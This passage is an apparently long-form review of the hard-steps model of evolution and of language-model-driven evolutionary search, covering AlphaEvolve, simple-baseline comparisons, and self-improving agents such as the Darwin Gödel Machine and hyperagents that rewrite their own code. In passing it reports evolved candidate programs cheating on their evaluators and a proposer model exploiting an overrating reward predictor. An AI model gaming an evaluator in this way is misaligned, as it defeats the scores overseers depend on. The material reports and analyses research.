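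The timing can still indicate how many hard locks there were. Let step i have a small constant chance λᵢ of happening per year. The chance of completing n steps by time t is then approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Dividing this by the same expression for the whole habitable period T removes the difficulties of the steps, and gives the share of successful planets that finish by time t:

share finished by t = (t/T)ⁿ

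The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t/T = 4.5/5.6 ≈ 0.80.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 14 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

Hanson calculated that, with seven hard steps, the observed result would occur on 21% of successful planets. That is too common to support Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that there were probably fewer than eight, and the usual 5% threshold would allow up to thirteen. Hundreds of hard steps are still excluded, so luck cannot have sped up every stage of the evolution of intelligence.

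The model also limits how many hard steps could be recent. If there were seven and the last was the appearance of humans, the other six were equally likely to fall anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell within the last six million years is about 0.8%, so at most one hard step very likely separates humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees.

This is encouraging for engineers, but a single step could have required any amount of luck. The difficulties cancel out of the formula, so the timing would look the same whether the average wait for that step was ten billion years or 10¹⁰⁰ years. The timing also would not reveal luck in which design appeared first, if the first design takes over and blocks all others. Even if most early nervous systems were dead ends that blocked better ones, the planets that happened to get a good one would show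 no unusual delay.

### Were there any hard steps?

The number of steps depends heavily on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Carter originally used the Sun's full lifetime of about ten billion years, which left room for only one or two. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), using newer and shorter estimates. The candidates also vary, but *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) found that five were most popular: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

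Mills and colleagues propose that none of these steps was hard. The usual evidence that a step was hard is that it happened only once, but they point out that other occurrences could have left no trace. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such a small group had lived a billion years earlier and died out, nobody would know it had existed.

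A successful innovation can also prevent itself from evolving again, either by filling its niche or by destroying the conditions in which it arose. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which ended the chemical conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared late because complex cells and animals could not evolve until the environment changed, for instance until oxygen levels rose. Each step might have followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

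Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that environmental change could explain any particular step, but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. The major changes are roughly evenly spaced through the Earth's history, and the gaps between them are similar in length to the roughly one billion years the planet has left. This is the pattern to expect if there were hard steps, and he considers it a remarkable coincidence if there were not. He also asks why the universe looks empty if intelligence evolves reliably.

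The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers choose candidate steps partly for being well spaced. The time remaining isn't subject to that choice, but it is a single number, and Mills and colleagues cite estimates from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. The lack of visible alien civilisations could also be due to barriers that come after intelligence evolves, such as civilisations destroying themselves or being unable to travel between stars. Hanson objects that Mills and colleagues do not discuss how large such a later barrier would have to be.

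Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. Photosynthesis appeared about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells at least a billion years before the changes that led to large animals. If no further step could happen during such delays, and they add up to D, the expected time of the last step is

(n × T + D) / (n + 1)

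With T = 5.7 billion years and no delays, four steps give 4.56 billion years, about the age of the Earth. With delays of 1.5 billion years, two steps give 4.3 billion and three give 4.65 billion, so two or three steps fit best instead of four. Watson suggests photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates people from other animals as the hard steps. He also proposes testing the hard-steps model by looking for oxygen together with gases such as methane on distant planets. Finding them together would count against the model, because photosynthesis would probably have evolved there too.

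This dispute matters less for AI than the number of steps suggests. A programmer does not need to invent photosynthesis or complex cells, so a simulated mind would be no harder to evolve even if those steps were unlikely. A programmer also would not have to wait for oxygen, as Mills and colleagues think evolution did. Of Watson's three candidates, only the last concerns the design of minds. He includes it because he sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that this step was hard, since nearly every ability behind human technology exists to some degree in other animals.

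### What the argument adds now

In 2012 the evolutionary argument was a reason to believe that people could build capable AI at all. Existing systems are now much better evidence for that. Developers built them with gradient descent, using hundreds of trillions of times less computation than Cotra's evolution anchor, so Yudkowsky was right that the figure was far too high as a forecast.

However, this doesn't show that evolution from scratch would need little computation. Language models learned from text written by people, whose brains natural selection had already produced. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as one of two great bottlenecks in the history of life, along with the genetic code. If that is right, a language model starts out past the bottleneck most relevant to minds, because its training data are full of language. The computation needed to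 train it is therefore weak evidence of how much luck or computation our ancestors needed to develop language.

The argument from problem difficulty still has some force for abilities that present systems lack. Human brains show that a physical system can have those abilities, and the timing evidence makes it unlikely that evolution needed a long series of improbable inventions after the chimpanzee split. But it may have needed one, and the argument gives engineers no method for finding it.

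The argument from evolutionary algorithms has lost most of its practical importance, at least for a search that starts with random programs. No likely increase in computing power would make such a search feasible soon, and nobody knows how to estimate the reductions in the computation required that might make it feasible. A search that starts from a trained language model is different because its first candidates can already read, write and program.

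## Language models as the source of variation

Blind mutation wastes most of its trials. In the 100-bit problem, it needs about 270 evaluations to correct the last wrong bit. If the search were limited to ten bits that included the wrong one, flipping them one at a time would take at most ten evaluations. Language models narrow the search over programs in a similar way. They are trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics, so most of the changes they propose run, and many are changes an engineer might have tried.

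Using a language model to propose variations is closer to Turing's plan than to natural selection, with the model in the place of his experimenter. But the model's knowledge can also mislead the search. If the wrong bit is not among the ten that the informed proposer considers, the proposer never finds it, whereas blind mutation can eventually reach any string.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

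Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) established the method. A small language model trained on code rewrote a single Python function of ten to twenty lines, a computer ran each version, and the best versions went into later prompts. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions and better rules for packing items into bins, but it needed millions of samples from the model, and a larger model did not help.

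AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can edit hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and performs better when the underlying model is better. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counted four mathematical problems on which FunSearch had succeeded and thirteen on which AlphaEvolve had.

The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, with markers around the parts it may change, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

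1. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration. It favours high scores but preserves variety, using ideas from quality-diversity algorithms and from "island" models, in which several populations evolve separately.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and some instructions. In the example, an earlier program had reached 79.6% accuracy and the parent 86.2%.
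3. A language model proposes an edit. Here it comments that the network is too simple, then adds layers and switches to a training method that also keeps the weights small. The edit lists passages to find in the parent and the text that should replace them.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests so that bad candidates fail early, since a full evaluation may take 100 hours of computing.
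5. The new program goes into the database with its scores and can become a parent.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors, describes the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the fitness function. The child program inherits whatever code the model's edit leaves unchanged. The model can also combine ideas from several of the extra programs in the prompt, which is a kind of recombination.

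For many mathematical problems, the evolved program searches for the answer rather than being the answer itself. Each new program might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from poor starting points, and later ones specialised in refining constructions that were already good. For matrix multiplication, the evolved programs used gradient descent, which therefore ran inside the evolutionary loop.

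### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike Strassen's, they do not work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

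Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve fit 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it, compared with the previous record of 592. For 26 circles packed into a unit square, it raised the largest known sum of their radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

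In Google's own computing, AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would use half of each scores −3, while one on which it would use 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25. The rule therefore favours a balanced fit, which avoids leaving memory free on machines that have no processor capacity left to use it. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

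Google chose this rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it. Jurvetson's complaint that evolved programs are inscrutable is therefore weaker when a language model writes short programs in ordinary code, though it still applies to the model itself.

AlphaEvolve also produced a 23% speedup in a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Another edit removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, although other design software independently found the same saving.

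Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year in public, describes it as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It also reports 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. On 9 July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), quotes the payments company Klarna, which tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4%.

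These are customers' own figures in a sales announcement, and they compare AlphaEvolve with the customers' previous software, not with another search method. In one claim, researchers at Old Dominion University reported that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but the formula was very probably in Gemini's training text, which makes it hard to separate discovery from recall.

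People also contribute a great deal by how they set up a problem. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical experiments took a matter of hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts working for many months to discover the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

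### Simple baselines

None of these results shows how much the evolutionary loop contributed, since a good language model and a reliable evaluator might have found the same programs without it. Novikov and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of its improved descendants. The system then did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the problem of touching spheres. But the test removed the whole evolutionary loop at once, so it doesn't show whether a simpler loop would have been enough.

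Such tests are rare. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommending and ranking items. None of the developers had compared their system with a random search on the same budget.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two deliberately simple methods. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Conditioned sampling works in rounds, and each new prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. On most tasks, the paper compares these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve has elaborate rules for choosing parents, rejects programs too similar to earlier ones, and divides the work among several language models.

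| Tasks | Budget for each task | Evolutionary system | Random sampling did at least as well | Conditioned sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with its runs, so poor configuration is unlikely to explain its results. But ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could have had a large effect. The results suggest that a model can often gain as much from a random selection of its earlier working programs as from a carefully chosen one. They do not show that a model gains nothing from its earlier attempts, since random sampling lost most of the machine learning competitions.

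Cheap methods generally do well, but they fell short on the problem of touching spheres. On a $20 budget, both baselines reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of evolution alone either.

Changing the problem often mattered more than changing the search. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published circle packing in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On a Fourier analysis problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, a further drop about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

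They also had the systems design scaffolds (the code and prompts around a language model) for solving competition mathematics problems. The evolved scaffolds scored well during the search but did worse on new problems than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Each scaffold's score came from too few trials, so selection favoured scaffolds that had scored well by chance. Over ten repeated evaluations, there was almost no difference between the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and those from random sampling. Retesting the most promising candidates before choosing one produced a better scaffold.

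### Budgets and rankings

Luck also affects comparisons between evolutionary methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on five tasks with the same language model: OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for selecting parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. They ran each method 40 independent times on each task, with 200 iterations per run, for a total of 8,000 proposals per method on each task.

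The rankings changed with the number of runs. One task, the Heilbronn problem, is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Method | Average score of one run (× 100) | Best score from 40 runs (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 3.039 | 3.498 |
| EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.931 | 3.388 |

A method with erratic results gains more from extra runs. Suppose one method always scores 70, while another has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 60. The first has the better average, but over 40 runs the second has a 98.5% chance of scoring 100 at least once. Most studies report between one and three runs, so their conclusions about which method is better can easily be wrong.

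The best way to divide a budget among runs also varied. With about 800 proposals on a task that involved scheduling work for language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. Rankings can also change when a candidate cheats, as the apparent winner did on another scheduling task.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), the same team, Oved, Pony and colleagues, argued that even comparing equal numbers of proposals is unfair, because some proposals use far more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains the current program and some of its predecessors. A fresh attempt based only on the task description used 4,000 to 6,000. For the same number of proposals, evolution therefore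 uses about six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

With the same number of tokens, and after removing programs that cheated, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that much of evolution's advantage is often an accounting artefact.

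Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. Counting tokens instead of proposals reduced evolution's average lead over sampling only from about 9% to 7%, and 11 of the 15 leads were already 5% or less. Six times as many samples make little difference once sampling has stopped improving, and evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. A lead of 5% is also not always small. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary methods beat sampling by 4%, while AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by only 0.07%.

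The size of the lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, evolution's lead averaged 30% on three computer systems tasks and exceeded 50% on one of them.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Much of what search procedures add to the basic loop appears to be optional. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, generating more than 3.1 million candidates. No procedure was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives. It worked better to select among the searches themselves by starting several procedures, dropping those that were doing badly and giving their remaining budget to the rest.

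*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduced the population to one program. In each round, the language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the current program, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. This is nearly the same rule as in the 100-bit example, with a language model in place of random bit flips. Hill sampling beat AlphaEvolve's score on two of three problems. On circle packing, it also beat the best published result in under five hours on eight processors, though only by about three parts in a billion.

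Beck and colleagues also tried evolving the model's weights. This raised the average score of the model's programs but not the best score, and it worked less well than repeatedly sampling from the unchanged model. A search for a record is judged by its best program, so training that improves the average can make the search worse.

Hill sampling is still evolutionary, since it varies programs, scores them and lets new programs inherit from earlier ones. It did better than repeatedly editing the original program on two of the three problems, which suggests that building on successful programs matters more than maintaining a varied population. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved programs for sharing a mobile network's capacity, also supports keeping the evolutionary loop. With 64 proposals per run, prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts,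 while all the evolutionary versions kept improving.

These searches are often inefficient. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted, so the models kept returning to the same ideas, a weakness one would expect of informed variation. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, although each run had 100 iterations.

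Many of the gains late in a run came from adjusting numbers in the program. When Pelleriti and colleagues took a program from the middle of a run and tuned its numerical settings with a standard method, 24 trials were enough to match or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. This favours using evolution to find a program's structure and a less computationally demanding method to tune its numbers. It also suggests that many of these searches do not accumulate the long chains of innovations that natural evolution did, though one program in the matrix multiplication work took 15 successive mutations.

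### Search inside the model

In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics results that one of its models had obtained mostly from a single prompt per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

This challenges the idea that difficult discoveries require an explicit evolutionary loop, but the two kinds of task differ. AlphaEvolve works best where partial success earns a better score, as a slightly tighter packing does. A proof is either correct or not, so an external search gets the same score for every failed attempt, however close it came. A model that can recognise a promising but unfinished argument has guidance that a pass-or-fail evaluator cannot provide.

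A single prompt can also involve many attempts. A reasoning model can propose an approach, find a flaw and try something else before it answers, and a team of agents can explore several approaches and compare them. Some of the selection has also moved into training, where reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviors that led to successful answers. Trying several approaches in this way is still search, but it need not be evolutionary, because the model can abandon or combine approaches without keeping a population or scoring them.

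An external evaluator remains valuable when nobody can work out the score by reasoning alone. For example, the surest way to find out how fast a program runs on a particular chip is to run it there. But a capable agent can run such tests itself, keep the fastest version and edit it again, carrying out much of AlphaEvolve's loop without a separate program to direct it.

The external loop may therefore add less as models improve. On circle packing, independent sampling with GPT-5 mini fell up to 4% short of the evolutionary methods, while random sampling with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2% of ShinkaEvolve. However, those experiments used different prompts and budgets, and the large gains from evolution with Gemini 2.5 Flash do not fit a simple trend. A better test would give successive generations of models the same problems and the same number of tokens, with and without the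 loop. If the loop's advantage disappeared with newer models even on problems like Heilbronn's, explicit evolution would look like a temporary aid for models that could not yet manage a long search themselves.

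## Searching for learning algorithms and self-improving agents

When evolutionary search improves a program that is part of an AI system, it may also make the next search better, so the process might speed itself up. By contrast, AlphaEvolve does not itself improve when it finds a better warehouse route. Researchers have searched for better learning rules, better scaffolds around language models, and better recipes for training the models themselves.

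### Learning rules

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google Research project, searched for learning algorithms with few built-in assumptions, starting from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. Mutations added, removed or altered instructions, which were mostly simple mathematical operations. A program's fitness was its accuracy on small image-classification tasks. Evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and its training method, then added refinements that people had already invented, such as averaging the weights over time. Almost all random programs learn nothing, so the search needed vast numbers of trials, which was possible only because the programs and tasks were tiny.

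*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started with working code for three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC, PPO and DQN) and used a language model to rewrite it. It divided the code into five components, which determine how the agent represents its observations, how it estimates future reward, what error it minimises when learning those estimates, how it changes its behaviour, and how it explores.

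Changing everything at once usually breaks an algorithm, while changing one component at a time misses combinations that work well together. RLDiscover does both in turn. At first the language model rewrites single components in batches, and each batch goes to the component with the highest value of

average gain so far + c√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of batches so far, n is the number used on that component, and c shrinks as the search goes on. After 20 batches, c is about 0.63. A component with eight batches and an average gain of 0.1 then scores 0.49, while one with two batches and no gain scores 0.77, so the search favors the component it has tried less. When changing components separately stops producing gains, RLDiscover merges the best ones and lets the model change several together.

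Testing takes most of the compute, since a candidate's score is the performance of an agent trained with it. Training agents in full for 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. RLDiscover gives each candidate one run of 50,000 steps, the more promising ones two runs of 200,000, and each of five finalists three runs of a million. This takes about 87 GPU-hours in total.

Evolution improved on Li and colleagues' own basic versions in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. On nine of the SAC tasks, they also started from stronger open-source code, and the median gain fell to 2.6%. These are the average returns on four of the nine:

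| Task | Basic version | Evolved from it | Open-source version | Evolved from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |

On four of the nine tasks, evolution from the basic version produced programs that scored below the handwritten open-source code. Much of the headline gain therefore came from catching up with existing code. The smallest gains over the open-source code, around half a percent, could also be luck, because the reported program is the best of five finalists and results vary widely between runs. One evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs of the same robot task.

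The searches repeatedly produced similar solutions. In 16 of 17 SAC tasks and all five PPO tasks, the winning program used an error measure that limits the influence of extreme values instead of the usual squared error. This choice is sensible but not new, since statisticians have long used such measures.

DiscoRL, the 2025 learning rule from Google DeepMind that outperformed human-designed ones, was found by gradient descent rather than evolution. The rule is a neural network whose output determines how an agent updates its predictions and behaviour. The outer loop trains agents with this rule, calculates how a small change to the network's weights would have affected their later performance, and adjusts the weights accordingly. DiscoRL is good evidence that a search can find learning rules, but it does not support evolution over other search methods. Its rule is also much harder to read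 than code. When RLDiscover made little progress on Ant, Li and colleagues could see from the program that three components had not changed, and concluded that the search needed a better starting point.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) evolved optimisers for problems where the only feedback is a score. Each optimiser is itself an evolutionary search, not a method for training neural networks, though a small neural network adjusts the search as it runs. A language-model agent edits the optimiser's code, which trains this network, and a "hyper agent" rewrites both that agent's instructions and its own.

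Yu and colleagues report that after 100 rounds there were "performance leaps" over the best human-made systems of 121.7% on ordinary problems, 114.7% on problems with constraints and 104.3% on problems with several objectives. An optimiser's score measures how much of the distance it covers from its starting value to the best possible value, so it cannot exceed 1. The figures can be percentage increases only if every human-made system scored below a half. They may instead be the new system's scores as percentages of the best human-made systems' scores, in which case the gains are about 22%, 15% and 4%.

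### An agent that edits its own code

Most work on self-improving agents changes the scaffold around the language model, not the model itself. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to a scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to a model's weights, while changes to the weights last longer and can help with many tasks.

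The theoretical model for such agents is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats this cycle:

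1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and having many offspring lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. **Edit.** The parent examines the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
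4. **Keep.** Every agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, in which an agent must make a required change to a real software project. In 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Choosing the best of about 80 agents inflates the result somewhat, but with 200 tasks the standard error is only about 3.5 percentage points, so luck cannot explain a 30-point rise. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run.

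A human engineer might have made the same changes. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace particular pieces of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. The final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the leading closed systems. Because the starting agent was deliberately simple, most of the improvements were ones engineers had already found.

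Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with each of its main features removed in turn. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, even after later agents became better at coding. Scores improved early on and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always edited its latest working version, so a single bad change made later progress harder. The full system outscored both versions on both benchmarks. As in Avida, the path to the best agent included setbacks. At iterations 4 and 56, the new agent scored below its parent.

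The evolved agents also worked outside the conditions of their own search:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

During the SWE-bench search, the agents ran on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer Claude 3.7 did no better than 3.5 in the starting scaffold, but it solved three times as many tasks in the evolved one. A poor scaffold can evidently keep a model from solving most of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The result in the last row is less impressive and suggests that some of what evolution found on Polyglot was useful mainly on that benchmark.

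The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the language model's weights stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite the model's training code, but they left this for later because training is expensive. Their system therefore learned to use the model better without improving the model itself.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed step that reads the test results and writes the instructions for the next edit. It also relies on the tasks being coding tasks, because an agent that gets better at them should also get better at editing its own code. Improvement at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not have this benefit.

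*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that makes the improvements into a single program, all of which an agent can edit. In the main experiments, the choice of parents and the scoring in the outer loop stayed fixed. The agents worked on two unfamiliar jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table shows median scores over five runs, on tasks that the search never used.

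| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement, because the starting agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format. Tossing a coin and answering in the right format would score 0.5, so the real gain in judgement is much smaller than 0.71. The lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, but hyperagents clearly matched that version without anyone adapting them to the job.

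Some edits concerned the improvement process itself. Without being asked, agents wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes on which versions had worked and why. One note recorded that a change had made an agent accept 94% of papers, and the next edit corrected this.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such additions help elsewhere by moving the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improver, let it produce 50 new agents, and measured how much better the best one did than the agent it started from. The gain was 0 with the original improver and 0.630 with the evolved one. Moving only the improver gave a gain of 0.620, and moving only the part that does the task gave 0.100. The benefit therefore came from a better method of improving agents. Its size is less certain, because the agents again started from zero and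 had to learn the answer format.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent revise its method during a search. The agent decides how many candidates to try before reviewing the results, and it can then change how it selects parents, what it remembers, how it directs its helpers, or how it diagnoses problems. It can undo a change that does not work without losing the candidates found so far. On ten programming contest tasks, Organon scored 20.5% higher on average than EvoX, which can revise fewer parts of its search. But the budget counts only candidates and leaves out the computation the agent uses to study its records and rewrite itself. Oved and colleagues found that this way of counting can make the more elaborate method look better than it is.

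### Improving the model

Testing a change to a language model's training can take days of computing, so researchers have to choose which changes to try. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights to propose changes to the design or training of a small language model. The larger model's reward was the resulting reduction in the small model's prediction error. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using gradient descent rather than evolution.

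Reinforcement learning needed about 25,600 proposals, and training one small model took about 45 GPU-hours. Measuring every reward directly would therefore have taken 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million, so Lin and colleagues had a second, frozen language model predict how well each proposal would work, based at first on the results of 100 real experiments. They periodically tested the proposals with the highest predictions and added the results to the predictor's records. These updates were essential because, when the records stayed fixed, the proposer increasingly proposed ideas that the predictor overrated, and the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

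On new tasks, the trained model's proposals reduced the error of ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. Before training, its proposals had increased the error by 0.008. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6-sol achieved a reduction of 0.0065, and giving it the results of 300 experiments did not help. The trained model's lead was inconsistent, however. In direct comparisons it beat GPT-6-sol only 57% of the time, or 52% when GPT-6-sol had the experimental results. On diffusion language models it won more often, 83% of the time without those results and 72% with them.

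Here a language model improved other language models, all of them much smaller. Nobody used its proposals to train a better 27-billion-weight proposer, which would make the process self-improving.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people at choosing experiments for eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model or person describes each experiment and interprets the result, but the same coding agent runs them all, so the test does not depend on programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert on each task.

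The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs for a given score / compute the model needs for the same score

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

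The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows. Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours but had already reached 0.95 after 20. A model that is always about 5% ahead reaches 1 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2 even though its final score is only 1.05. The multiplier is the right measure if computing time is what limits research, but it makes small differences in quality look large.

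Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the final submissions against the published literature for original ideas, and none contained a new component. The experts' submissions contained none either, though people sometimes criticize AI researchers for this lack of originality. The tasks may not need new ideas, or may not allow time for them.

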